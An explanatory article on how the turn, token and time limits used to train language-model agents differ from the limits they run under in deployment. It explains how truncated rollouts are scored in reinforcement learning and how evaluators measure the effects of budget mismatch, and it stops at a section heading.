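# Mismatch between training-time and deployment-time budgets for AI agents

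## Budgets in training and in deployment

Here, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, searching, and editing files. It reads the result of each action and continues until it submits its work. Developers usually train agents in episodes of limited length, and users then run them under a different limit. A coding agent trained with at most 60 actions per episode may get 150 in use, or 20, or no fixed limit. The training budget is the limit during training, the deployment budget is the limit when someone uses or tests the agent, and a budget mismatch is any difference between the two.

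### The agent loop

A language model by itself only generates text. The software around it, called the harness, puts the task into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, runs the tool call in the reply, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. One pass through this cycle is a turn. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026), an engineering note on training coding agents, defines a harness as a system prompt plus the logic that orchestrates one attempt at a task. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together. The harness also enforces limits.

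Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a typical case, a coding agent that resolves issues in software repositories. The agent has four tools: one for running shell commands, one for searching, one for viewing and editing files, and one for declaring the work finished, which ends the run. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the end of the episode.

Reinforcement learning improves the agent by scoring rollouts. When a DeepSWE rollout ends, the training system runs the project's tests on the modified code and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. No individual turn earns anything. In the group-relative methods now common for agents, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, set out for very long coding tasks, the model attempts each task $N$ times and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. In a simple version, rollout $i$ with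 reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j .$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts more probable and every action in the failed ones less probable, whether or not it was useful. If all eight fail, as often happens, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent this way in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, and about half of the groups in their baseline run contained only failures.

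### Turns, tokens and time

A turn budget caps the number of cycles. A token budget caps the amount of text, counted in the word fragments that models read and write. A wall-clock budget caps elapsed time, including time spent waiting for commands to finish. Many systems apply several caps at once. For example, DeepSWE's training had a maximum number of steps, a maximum context length and a 20-minute timeout.

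The model's context window, the number of tokens it can attend to at once, is a further limit. Every turn adds a tool call and its output to the conversation. Unless the harness removes something, the window fills up and the run has to stop, so the window acts as a token budget even if nobody set one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, separates three properties that people often conflate: how many steps a task needs, how many tokens a model can attend to, and whether the system retains information across steps or sessions. These can vary independently. For example, some harnesses compact the conversation by replacing old turns with a summary, which lets a run continue well past the point where the full history would have filled the window. Wang and colleagues describe runs that process around a million tokens, counting earlier text each time the model rereads it.

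Which limit stops a run first depends on what the agent does, and raising any other limit has no effect. Suppose a harness allows 60 turns, 65,536 tokens of context and 20 minutes, and the agent would need 70 turns to find a bug, fix it, test the fix and submit. The prompt takes 4,000 tokens. An ordinary turn takes ten seconds and adds 600 tokens, close to the average in the baseline run of Tang and colleagues. Early on, the agent prints two long source files, which add an extra 15,000 tokens each. Four of its first 28 turns run a slow test suite and take four minutes each instead of ten seconds. The 20 minutes run out at the end of turn 28. Without the time limit, the conversation would have outgrown the context window in turn 53. With only the turn limit, the run would have stopped at turn 60. If the agent had never printed the two files, the context window would have lasted past turn 100.

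Token and time limits also affect each other. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which a misconfigured context budget made 98.3% of full-summary attempts fail. The agents lost most of their history and repeated work they had already done, which raised average turns from 22 to 30 and caused more runs to reach their time limits.

### Termination and truncation

An episode terminates when the task itself ends it, because the agent has submitted its answer, succeeded, or failed beyond repair. It is truncated when only the budget ends it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), the paper behind a widely used library of training environments, illustrates the difference with a car race. If the race ends after a fixed number of laps, it doesn't matter whether the car would crash just past the finish line, but if the experimenter only stopped the episode there, the car should cross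 the line able to keep racing. Learning algorithms that estimate future reward set it to zero after termination, but after truncation they use an estimate of what the agent could still have earned.

It is usually easy to tell whether a coding agent's run was truncated or complete. Tang and colleagues count a rollout as truncated when it exceeds the turn limit or the context limit, but count a patch submitted on the last turn as complete. Scoring at test time tends to be stricter. Epoch AI counts context overruns and agent timeouts as failures on one coding benchmark whose results it republishes. In training, a truncated run may never produce an answer to score, as *LexiHorizon* (2026) notes of search agents, and how such runs are handled affects what the agent learns about long attempts.

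When a user has a real deadline, meeting it is part of the task. A training cutoff is mostly for the trainer's convenience, but the agent may have no way to tell the two apart.

### Enforced, announced and believed budgets

"The budget" can mean three things. The enforced budget is the limit the harness applies. The announced budget is the limit the agent is told, in the prompt or by the harness, and it can be wrong or missing. The believed budget is the limit the agent acts as if it expects, which can only be inferred from its behavior. Calling it "believed" does not imply that the agent has an inner belief.

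An agent might train under a 60-turn cap without being told the cap, then be deployed with 150 turns. On hard tasks, it starts wrapping up around turn 50 even though it hasn't found the fault. The enforced budget is 150 turns, there is no announced budget, and the behavior fits a believed budget of about 60. The behavior would also fit an agent that overrates its own patches, so one such observation does little to show which explanation is right. An agent's policy is budget-blind if the agent has no information about its total or remaining budget, and budget-conditioned if the agent receives its budget as an input and can act differently under different budgets.

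Budget announcements can come during a run as well as at the start. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) inserted notices into training runs when the step budget or the context window was nearly used up, among other hints meant to help agents that lose track of their remaining steps or give up early. Tang and colleagues' harness posts reminders when 30, 12 and 5 turns remain, or when the remaining context falls to about 24,600, 12,300 and 6,100 tokens. Because these thresholds are fixed numbers rather than fractions of the budget, the same reminder can appear at different points in a run. The first turn reminder comes halfway through a 60-turn limit but after turn 120 of a 150-turn limit, assuming the harness counts down from the limit in force.

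### Why training limits are short

Rollouts use a lot of compute. The baseline run of Tang and colleagues collected 16,928 of them at an average of about 32,000 tokens each, or roughly 545 million tokens for one small model. Compute also grows faster than the number of turns, because each model call takes in the whole conversation so far. At 600 new tokens a turn and with no compaction, the calls in a 60-turn run take in about 1.1 million tokens in total. A run of 150 turns, two and a half times as long, takes in about 6.8 million, roughly six times as many. Servers avoid most of the repeated computation by keeping intermediate results in GPU memory, but these results take up more memory as the conversation grows. *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling rollouts, describes how running short of memory leads to smaller batches, interrupted requests and compute-intensive recomputation.

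In synchronous training, the next update cannot start until every rollout in the batch has finished, and a few are always much slower than the rest. *Heddle* (2026), which proposes another scheduling system, profiled coding rollouts and found that the slowest took more than four times as long as the median, leaving much of the cluster idle. In group-relative methods, one slow rollout also delays its whole group, because the average in the formula above needs all $N$ rewards. According to NVIDIA's engineers, a training step for coding tasks takes about 20 minutes at best, compared with about seven for their other environments. Capping rollout length is a crude way to limit the wait.

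Learning also tends to become less stable as episodes lengthen. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) attributes this to noise, because the same early action can lead to very different final rewards depending on what happens afterwards, and the variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with identical decision rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution required. They found that greater length alone was enough to cause severe instability.

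Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence about long tasks but weaker evidence for short limits, because they varied how many actions a task needs, while a budget limits how many the harness permits. The remedies in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* were subgoals and higher-level actions that bundle several steps, neither of which caps the number of turns. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) tested turn limits more directly, with mixed results. A fixed 50-turn training limit helped on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several apps, but led to instability on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling.

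Some developers are moving away from short limits. *KLong* (2026) gradually extends its timeouts during training. Wang and colleagues trained a flagship Qwen model with 700,000 tokens per rollout, using a scheduler that moves idle GPUs from generating rollouts to updating the model. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents with a 128K context and more than 75 turns. Extending an ordinary recipe to that length was inefficient because the agents made poor use of long, compute-intensive rollouts early in training.

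### Mismatch as ordinary practice

Tang and colleagues document their limits unusually clearly. Training rollouts had at most 60 turns and 64K tokens of context, while evaluation allowed 150 turns and 128K tokens. They kept the training limits shorter mainly to save money, since training needs several rollouts per task for every update. An evaluation run makes only one attempt per task, so it can leave the agent room to read, verify and submit. Citing Kim and colleagues, they add that shorter horizons can make reinforcement learning more stable. They also point to two earlier coding agents that were trained with tighter limits than they later ran with, SkyRL-Agent and *Kimi-Dev* (2025). Kimi-Dev's developers fine-tuned a model on recorded agent runs, so that it learned by imitation rather than by reward, and then ran it with twice the context.

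| Source | Limit in training | Limit in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 60 turns, 64K tokens | 150 turns, 128K tokens |
| Cao and colleagues | 50 turns, 32K tokens | 100 turns, 40K tokens |
| NVIDIA | 100 model calls and commands | 500 model calls and commands |
| *Kimi-Dev* | 64K tokens | 128K tokens, 100 turns |

The headline ratios can be misleading. Cao and colleagues doubled the turn limit but raised the context limit by only a quarter, so an agent that filled 32K tokens in 50 turns would, at the same rate, fill 40K at around turn 62 and never reach turn 100. Tang and colleagues evaluated every configuration under the same limits, which makes their comparison between training methods fair but doesn't show how the turns beyond the training limit affected the scores.

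All four cases gave the agent a larger budget in evaluation than in training, but a deployment budget can also be shorter or have no fixed end. An agent with a longer budget than it trained under may stop early and leave the extra turns unused. With a shorter budget, it may still be exploring when the harness cuts it off, before it has submitted anything. In an open-ended run, no cutoff stops an agent that keeps correcting work that was already good enough. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) observed this habit in the agent with the longest training horizon.

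## How a training limit shapes what an agent learns

A training limit can affect an agent that has never been told about it. The limit determines which attempts finish, and the training algorithm must assign some value to those that don't. Researchers worked out many of the effects of that choice using simulated robots and simple grid environments, years before language-model agents became common.

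### Deadlines and cutoffs

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two situations that can look identical in code. In the first, the deadline is part of the task, and the agent should do as well as it can in exactly $T$ steps. In the second, the task has no natural end, and the experimenter stops each episode after $T$ steps only so that the agent can restart from a new position and collect more varied experience. The two situations need different corrections, and Pardo and colleagues argued that researchers had largely overlooked both.

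If the deadline is real, the agent needs to see how much time remains. Otherwise it can't distinguish moments that differ only in the time left, even when the best action differs. The smallest example in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. In a ten-step episode, jumping immediately earns 1 and then loses 9, while jumping on the last step earns 1 and loses nothing. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to wait nine steps and then jump, but one that doesn't has to treat every step in A alike, so its best option is never to jump.

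If the limit never changes, elapsed time works as well as remaining time, and an agent can count it for itself, as Pardo and colleagues point out. The difference matters once the limit changes. In a twenty-step episode, an agent that sees the remaining time would wait 19 steps and still earn 1, while an agent that had learned to jump on step ten would do so again and then lose 1 on each of the next ten steps. A budget-blind language-model agent is closer to the second case, because it can tell from the conversation roughly how many turns it has used but not how many are left.

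Agents that receive the remaining time as an input can use it to adapt in useful ways. In one test environment, a driver stuck behind a slow queue could wait or try a risky overtaking move, and an agent with this input learned to choose based on the time and distance left. But the input can also lead agents to learn behavior that makes sense only under the training limit. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward. When trained with this input in 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

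### What a cut-off run would have earned

If the task has no real deadline, the agent shouldn't plan around one, and the problem is how the algorithm treats the last step. Many algorithms estimate the value $\hat v(s)$ of a state $s$, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. After each step, they move this estimate toward a target equal to the reward $r$ just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

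Pardo and colleagues drop the second part of the target at a termination but keep it at a truncation, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

The common mistake was to use the reward $r$ alone as the target both when an episode terminated and when it reached the time limit, as though no reward could follow the limit. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for staying upright and could do so forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, being upright is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If the code treats the cutoff as a termination, the last step of each episode has a target of 1 instead of 100. If the robot can't distinguish the last upright state from the others, this error lowers the value estimate for all of them. With one cutoff every 300 steps, the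 estimate settles at about 75, a quarter below the correct value.

The choice of target can also change which policy the agent learns. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner, 20 in the opposite corner, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps per episode. An ordinary agent learned to head for the nearest goal even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent with a clock headed for the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put. An agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to head for the reward of 50, which is the right policy when time is unlimited.

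Results on the hopping robot, Hopper, were more striking. After training with partial-episode bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps, it could keep hopping for at least a million steps, 5,000 times its training limit. A short limit therefore doesn't have to produce a short-sighted policy. But hopping is repetitive, and a robot that has hopped well for 200 steps has already encountered most of the situations it will face later. A coding agent on turn 100 may be dealing with a half-finished refactor of a kind that never came up in its 60-turn training runs. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping depends on reliable value estimates, and that the agent may need varied starting positions to explore states that short episodes wouldn't reach.

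These experiments required removing the time-limit wrapper from OpenAI Gym, the standard library at the time, because it treated a timeout as a termination. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, distinguishes the two in its interface. Towers and colleagues describe a wrapper, applied by default, that issues a separate truncation signal after a set number of steps, so the learning algorithm can choose the right target for each kind of ending.

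The group-relative methods common for language-model agents can't use this correction directly because they don't estimate the value of intermediate states, so they have no $\hat v(s')$ to insert at the cutoff. They do avoid the error that sent the ordinary agent in the grid toward goals it couldn't reach. That error arose because value spread from one estimate to the next, whereas these methods work from complete returns. They still can't learn behavior that depends on the remaining time if the agent can't infer how much is left, and the trainer still has to decide how to treat an unfinished attempt.

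### Scoring a truncated rollout

The best-known group-relative method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Take eight attempts at one task. Three submit a correct answer, two submit a wrong one, and the limit cuts off the other three.

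The simplest treatment gives a truncated attempt a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2025) trained a vision-language model to zoom in on parts of an image up to six times before answering. *AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang et al., 2026) reports that this training treats attempts over the limit as wrong. With this treatment, the average reward in the example is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five gets −0.77.

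Because the −0.77 also applies to useful searches early in a truncated attempt, training discourages the whole approach that led to a long run, which can change the agent's behavior on turn 3 as well as just before the limit. Training also teaches the agent to guess rather than run out of budget, since a guess might be right and a wrong one scores no worse than running out. This is the right lesson if the deadline is real, but it may be the wrong one if the trainer added the limit to save compute.

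A second treatment masks truncated attempts, so their actions contribute nothing to the update. Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-o3*, used it for another image-searching agent, trained with at most six turns and 32K tokens of context. They give two reasons. Nobody knows whether a truncated attempt would have succeeded, so scoring it as a failure adds noise. And because the limit was so low, more than 20% of attempts ran over at the start of training, so penalizing them would push the model to answer prematurely. However, masking also removes the penalty from truncated attempts that deserve one, such as an attempt in which the agent zooms in on the same empty corner six times.

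Implementations differ on whether masked attempts still count in the group's average. Lai and colleagues compute all eight advantages first and then set the three truncated ones to zero, which leaves +1.29 for the correct attempts and −0.77 for the wrong ones. If an implementation instead drops the truncated attempts before averaging, the group has three successes in five attempts, so the correct ones get +0.82 and the wrong ones −1.22. The truncated attempts provide no signal in either case.

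The difference is larger on hard tasks. If one of eight attempts quickly finds the right answer and the limit cuts off the other seven, Lai and colleagues' method gives the success an advantage of +2.65. It also averages the update over completed attempts only, so the success gets full weight instead of one-eighth. If the trainer instead drops the truncated attempts first, the success has nothing to be compared with, and the group provides no signal.

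Liang and colleagues instead have the model answer when the budget runs out and score that answer like any other. If one of the three forced answers is right, half of the eight attempts succeed, and each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The same idea could work for coding agents if the harness ran the project's tests on whatever the agent had changed by the cutoff.

A simplified model shows the overall effect on running to the limit. Treat the agent as choosing directly among three outcomes: finishing correctly, finishing wrongly and running to the limit. Let the probability $p$ of running to the limit be 3/8, as in the example. The gradient then changes the score that the policy gives to that outcome in proportion to

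$$g = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cut off}} A_i \;-\; p \sum_{i} A_i\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts the update averages over and the second sum includes only advantages that remain after any masking. The second term is there because the probabilities must sum to one, so making the finished attempts more likely overall makes running to the limit less likely.

| Treatment of the three cut-off attempts | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Push on running to the limit ($g$) |
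|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.29 |
| Masked after averaging | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Dropped before averaging | +0.82 | −1.22 | none | 0 |
| Forced to answer, one right | +1 | −1 | +1, −1, −1 | −0.13 |

Masking after averaging removes the direct penalty but leaves an indirect one, because the remaining advantages sum to +2.32 instead of zero and the update still favors finishing in general. The result of forcing an answer depends on how good the answers are. If one of the three is right, attempts that run to the limit do worse than the group as a whole, and training discourages them. If two are right, these attempts do slightly better than the group, and training slightly encourages them, at about +0.03. Forcing an answer is the only one of the four treatments that compares long attempts with short ones by what the agent had achieved by the cutoff.

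Real policies choose among thousands of actions, so these figures show little more than the direction of the effect. The best direct evidence comes from Lai and colleagues, who compared training with and without masking of truncated attempts. Both models trained under a six-turn limit and had more turns available at test time. On the hardest set of test questions, 14.2% of the masked model's correct answers took eight turns or more, compared with 1.1% for the model trained without masking. Because the comparison varied the treatment of truncated attempts, it supports the causal claim that penalizing truncation made long successful searches much rarer.

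Zheng and colleagues' model would be weaker evidence on its own. It also tends to be brief, and Lai and colleagues found that it zoomed only about once per question on one benchmark. At that average, a limit of six zooms can't be cutting off many attempts. Zheng and colleagues also found that without a bonus for correct answers that involved zooming, the model soon stopped zooming. Its brevity may come more from the underlying model's tendencies than from the limit.

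### How "submit now" carries over

Suppose a coding agent trains with a limit of 12 turns, and truncated attempts receive a reward of 0. After 10 turns, it has a patch that would pass the tests with probability 0.6. Five more turns of testing and revising, including the submission, would raise that probability to 0.9, but only two turns remain. Submitting now has an expected reward of 0.6, while starting the extra work leads to truncation and a reward of 0, so training makes the agent more likely to submit now.

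If the deployment limit is 40 turns, the agent reaches the same point with 30 left. The extra work would now fit, and continuing is worth 0.9. But a budget-blind policy receives the same task, conversation and patch as before, so it gives the same probabilities to its next action and submits, with a 40% chance of failure instead of 10%. A policy that receives the remaining budget as input could learn to submit when fewer than five turns are left and continue otherwise, if training included both cases.

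The agent could have learned this habit in two forms. It may have learned to submit whenever it has a plausible but untested patch. Or it may have learned to submit once the conversation reaches a certain length, since every training run that reached turn ten had exactly two turns left. Both lead to the same mistake here. But if the patch is ready on turn 4, the first habit leads the agent to submit immediately, while the second lets it keep testing.

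A short limit doesn't always produce either habit. Suppose the agent ignores conversation length, and at least five turns remain in a fraction $q$ of the training runs where it has an untested patch. Continuing then succeeds with probability $0.9q$ on average, compared with 0.6 for submitting, so training favors continuing if $q$ is above two thirds and submitting if it is below. A limit of 60 turns might therefore do no harm on tasks where agents usually have a patch by turn 20, but produce hasty submissions on tasks where the first patch usually comes around turn 57.

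Other ways of handling truncated attempts change this threshold. If the trainer drops them before averaging, it compares only attempts that finished. Of these, the ones that continued succeeded 90% of the time and the ones that submitted immediately 60%, so training favors continuing even if $q$ is small, as long as some of the longer attempts finish. This prepares the agent well for a 40-turn deployment but poorly for a strict 12-turn limit, where it would start the extra work with two turns left and never submit. If the trainer instead forces an answer at the cutoff, the result depends on the state of the work at that point. If the patch is still as good as before, continuing can only raise the chance of success. If half-finished revisions lower the patch's chance of passing to 0.3, continuing improves the overall chance only when $q$ is above one half.

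### Stopping points learned from examples

An agent can also learn when to stop by imitation, without a reward. Before reinforcement learning, Lai and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 6,000 demonstrations of image search, which another model had generated under a turn limit. They kept only the demonstrations that reached a correct answer. The data therefore excludes any search that needed more turns than the limit allowed, and every demonstration that reaches the last permitted turn answers on that turn. It is unclear how much this affected when the model stopped. The demonstrations seem to have made attempts longer, because reinforcement learning alone had tended to produce short responses with few turns.

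Capping the length of training examples doesn't necessarily teach a model to stop at that length. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that write out their reasoning before answering. The first training stage used examples of at most 16K tokens, but the 14-billion-parameter model often reasoned for far longer. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, it filled its 40,960-token context without finishing its reasoning in 60% of attempts.

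Teknium and colleagues then deliberately trained the model to stop reasoning at a set length. They had it reason about difficult problems, mostly in science and coding, and collected cases where it hadn't finished after 30,000 tokens. At that point they inserted the marker that closes the reasoning and had the model write an answer. In a second round of fine-tuning, they used these examples to train the model only on the closing marker and the marker that ends the whole response, not on the reasoning itself. Because the closing marker always came at the same length, however far the reasoning had progressed, its position was the obvious cue to learn. They describe the result as essentially a counting behavior.

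The marker worked almost perfectly as a limit. Across four benchmarks, the share of attempts that ran out of context before closing the reasoning fell from 18–60% to 0.2% or less. An earlier trial with the marker at 20,000 tokens stopped the model just as effectively but was much worse for its answers. The control run in that trial replaced the cut-off examples with ordinary ones from the first stage.

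| Benchmark score (%) | Before | Closed at 20K | Closed at 30K | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 48.7 | 27.3 | 46.8 | 44.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 57.4 | 55.7 | 60.2 | 52.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 46.0 |

Programming improved most in the control run, which had no cut-off examples, so the gain at 30,000 tokens isn't good evidence that the length training improved programming. The AIME 2025 and GPQA scores also changed by almost five points in the control, which makes the small changes at 30,000 tokens hard to interpret. But the changes in the control can't explain the drop of about 20 points on both mathematics tests at 20,000 tokens. Teknium and colleagues chose the larger budget because of these losses.

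The parts of the examples used for training also affected what the model learned. When Teknium and colleagues also trained the model on the cut-off reasoning in the same 20,000-token examples, it overran more often on three of the four benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the rate rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. They suspect that selecting for unfinished reasoning also selected for patterns that prolong reasoning, such as starting one alternative after another, and that the model learned to produce them.

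None of the examples linked the closing marker to the limit in force or to whether the model had solved the problem. The model would probably still stop reasoning at around 30,000 tokens if it had 100,000 available, but the evaluations did not test this because they allowed at most 40,960.

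## How a budget mismatch is measured

To find out whether an agent has learned a habit such as submitting too early, an evaluator has to run it under limits other than the one used in training. The result depends on both how many attempts the agent gets at each task and how long each attempt may last.

### Attempts and turns

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, combined the two numbers in a measure called Pass@(K,T). It is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may last at most $T$ turns. The evaluator runs the agent $n$ times on a task under the limit $T$, counts the successes $c_T$, and estimates

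$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_T}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$ recorded, are all failures. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times with a limit of 5 turns and ten times with a limit of 20. It succeeds twice with the 5-turn limit and five times with the 20-turn limit.

| Limit | Successes | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
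| 5 turns | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| 20 turns | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Three short attempts, which together use at most 15 turns, do about as well here as one long attempt. But extra attempts help only if a short attempt can succeed. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a search agent asked for the nationality of a film's director. The agent must find the director's name in one search before it can search for the nationality, so repeated attempts with a single search won't help unless the model can answer without the second search.

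At $K=8$, the difference between the two limits has almost disappeared. This matters for Pass@T, the measure that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) use in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, because it holds $K$ at 8 and varies only $T$. A task that the agent solves once in ten attempts scores 0.57 on Pass@T, but a user who runs the agent once has a 0.10 chance of success. Running it eight times helps only if the user can recognize a correct attempt, for example with a test suite.

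An evaluator can vary $T$ in two ways. One is to start new runs under each limit, as Zhai and colleagues did with 64 attempts per question at limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 searches. The other is to make one set of long runs and count every success after turn $T$ as a failure. For a budget-blind agent, the two methods should agree apart from chance, because the agent behaves the same way up to turn $T$ whatever the limit. METR (2026), a research organization that measures the capabilities of AI agents, notes that the methods are comparable only if a run depends on its past and not on expectations about the future. An agent that knows it has five turns may plan differently from one that knows it has fifty, though METR says the size of this effect in practice is unclear.

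Zhai and colleagues argue that Pass@(K,T) can never fall as the turn limit $T$ rises, because a run that succeeds within 5 turns would also succeed under a limit of 20. This holds if the agent doesn't know its limit, but an agent told that it has 20 turns may attempt an ambitious rewrite and fail where a quick fix would have passed.

The scoring rule can also hide a decline. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeatedly and scored each run by its best submission, so their curves could not fall. In runs where the models got no feedback on correctness, scoring the first or last submission instead lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away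 from it.

### Separating the training budget from other causes

Running one trained agent under several limits measures its sensitivity to the budget, but can't show that the training budget caused that sensitivity. Suppose an agent trained with 60 turns solves 30% of tasks with 20 turns, 52% with 60 and 57% with 150. The gain after 60 turns may be small because the agent learned to finish by then, because the remaining tasks are too hard for it, or because the underlying model already tended to finish early before any reinforcement learning.

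Comparing trained agents with the untrained base model helps with the last possibility. Zhai et al. and Zhu et al. both made this comparison, and Zhu et al. found that the trained agents' advantage shrinks under tight limits. But the comparison shows the effect of training as a whole. To isolate the effect of the training limit, the experimenter has to train otherwise identical agents under different limits and test each one under every limit. The grid below uses invented success rates, in percent.

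| Training budget | Tested with 20 turns | Tested with 60 turns | Tested with 150 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 38 | 44 | 45 |
| 60 turns | 30 | 52 | 57 |
| 150 turns | 22 | 50 | 63 |

Different comparisons within the grid answer different questions.

| Comparison | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Along a row | 52 to 57 for the 60-turn agent | Does this agent benefit from turns beyond its training budget? |
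| Down a column | 45, 57 and 63 with 150 turns | Which training budget is best for this deployment budget? |
| Along the diagonal | 38, 52 and 63 | How do agents perform when the two budgets match? |
| Gain in one row against gain in another | +5 against +13 from 60 to 150 turns | Does the training budget change how well an agent uses extra turns? |

The middle row alone is the single-agent test described above. The bottom row shows that the tasks do reward longer runs, since an agent trained with 150 turns gains 13 points between 60 and 150 turns. If the bottom row had also been flat, the tasks would have been the likelier reason for the middle row's result. Comparing gains also helps avoid mistaking a generally better agent for one that uses long budgets better. The last two agents score almost the same with 60 turns, but one gains 8 points more from the additional 90.

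Published experiments often fill in only part of such a grid. *From Player to Master* (2026) trained a model that manages an agent's memory on rollouts of either two or five turns, then tested both versions over ten consecutive games. The version trained on longer rollouts did better, and its lead grew as the games went on. Because both versions had the same test budget, the comparison covers only one column of the grid. It is evidence that rollout length in training mattered for ten-game play, but not that the shorter-trained version gained less from the extra games than it would have from a test matching its training budget.

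*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) varied both the training and test budgets of search agents, from 4 turns to 32. With three of the four training methods, agents scored about 5% higher when both budgets were 4 than when both were 32. Because this comparison changes both budgets at once, it can't show whether the agents learned less under the longer limit or used 32 turns badly at test time. The paper attributes the lower scores at 32 turns to unstable training on long episodes.

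Keeping agents "otherwise identical" is also hard. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), which varied task length instead of budget, gave two of its models 800 example actions at each length, enough for 200 complete four-action workflows but only 50 sixteen-action ones. A budget grid has the same problem. With equal numbers of rollouts, the 150-turn agent trains on more text and costs more to train, while with equal numbers of tokens it sees fewer attempts. An experimenter can report both versions, and should train several agents per row because reinforcement learning runs also differ by chance.

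### Confounds in the test

Some tasks can't be solved in a few turns, however the agent was trained. If a repair takes at least eight turns, every agent fails it under a limit of five. The structural upper bound at $T$ is the share of tasks that a perfect agent could solve within $T$ turns. Zhu and colleagues calculated this bound for four tasks. For FrozenLake, a game of crossing an icy grid without falling in, they used the shortest path on each map. For BFCL, they estimated it from the benchmark's annotated sequences of correct tool calls. In their programming and database tasks, every turn is a complete submission, so a perfect agent needs only one turn and the bound stays at 100%.

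The bound dropped at small $T$ on FrozenLake and BFCL, but both trained and untrained agents remained far below it. Impossible tasks therefore can't fully explain why the trained agents lost their advantage. The bound is generous, though, especially where it is 100%, because a real agent may need feedback on an earlier submission to solve a hard problem.

Models can also get worse as their context fills. An agent that trained with 60 turns and fails at turn 120 has exceeded both the number of turns and the context length it trained on. Compaction, which McFadyen and colleagues' harness applied whenever the context exceeded 130,000 tokens, changes the conditions further. One way to separate the effects of turn count and context length is to hold the turn limit fixed and vary how much old tool output stays in the conversation.

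Harness rules can end a run before the agent uses up its budget. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may be caused by a turn cap or timeout rather than a limit on what the agent could do with more compute. Their harness stopped a run when a separate model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. This rule would stop an agent that keeps resubmitting the same wrong answer, whether its budget was 5 million or 30 million tokens.

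The announced budget usually changes along with the enforced one. Zhu and colleagues' prompt lists the maximum number of turns, the number used and the number left, so changing $T$ changes both what the agent reads and when the harness stops it. An agent trained only with the full budget may do poorly at a quarter of it because it has too few turns, or because it has never seen such a low maximum in its prompt. Separating these causes requires runs that change only one of the two budgets, such as an announced limit of 60 turns with an enforced limit of 150.

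Ceiling effects can completely hide a mismatch. Agents in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* averaged between four and eight searches when they had 32 turns, and eight searches were nearly always enough to answer the questions. An agent that had learned to stop after eight searches would have scored almost as well as one able to use all 32 turns.

### How each run ended

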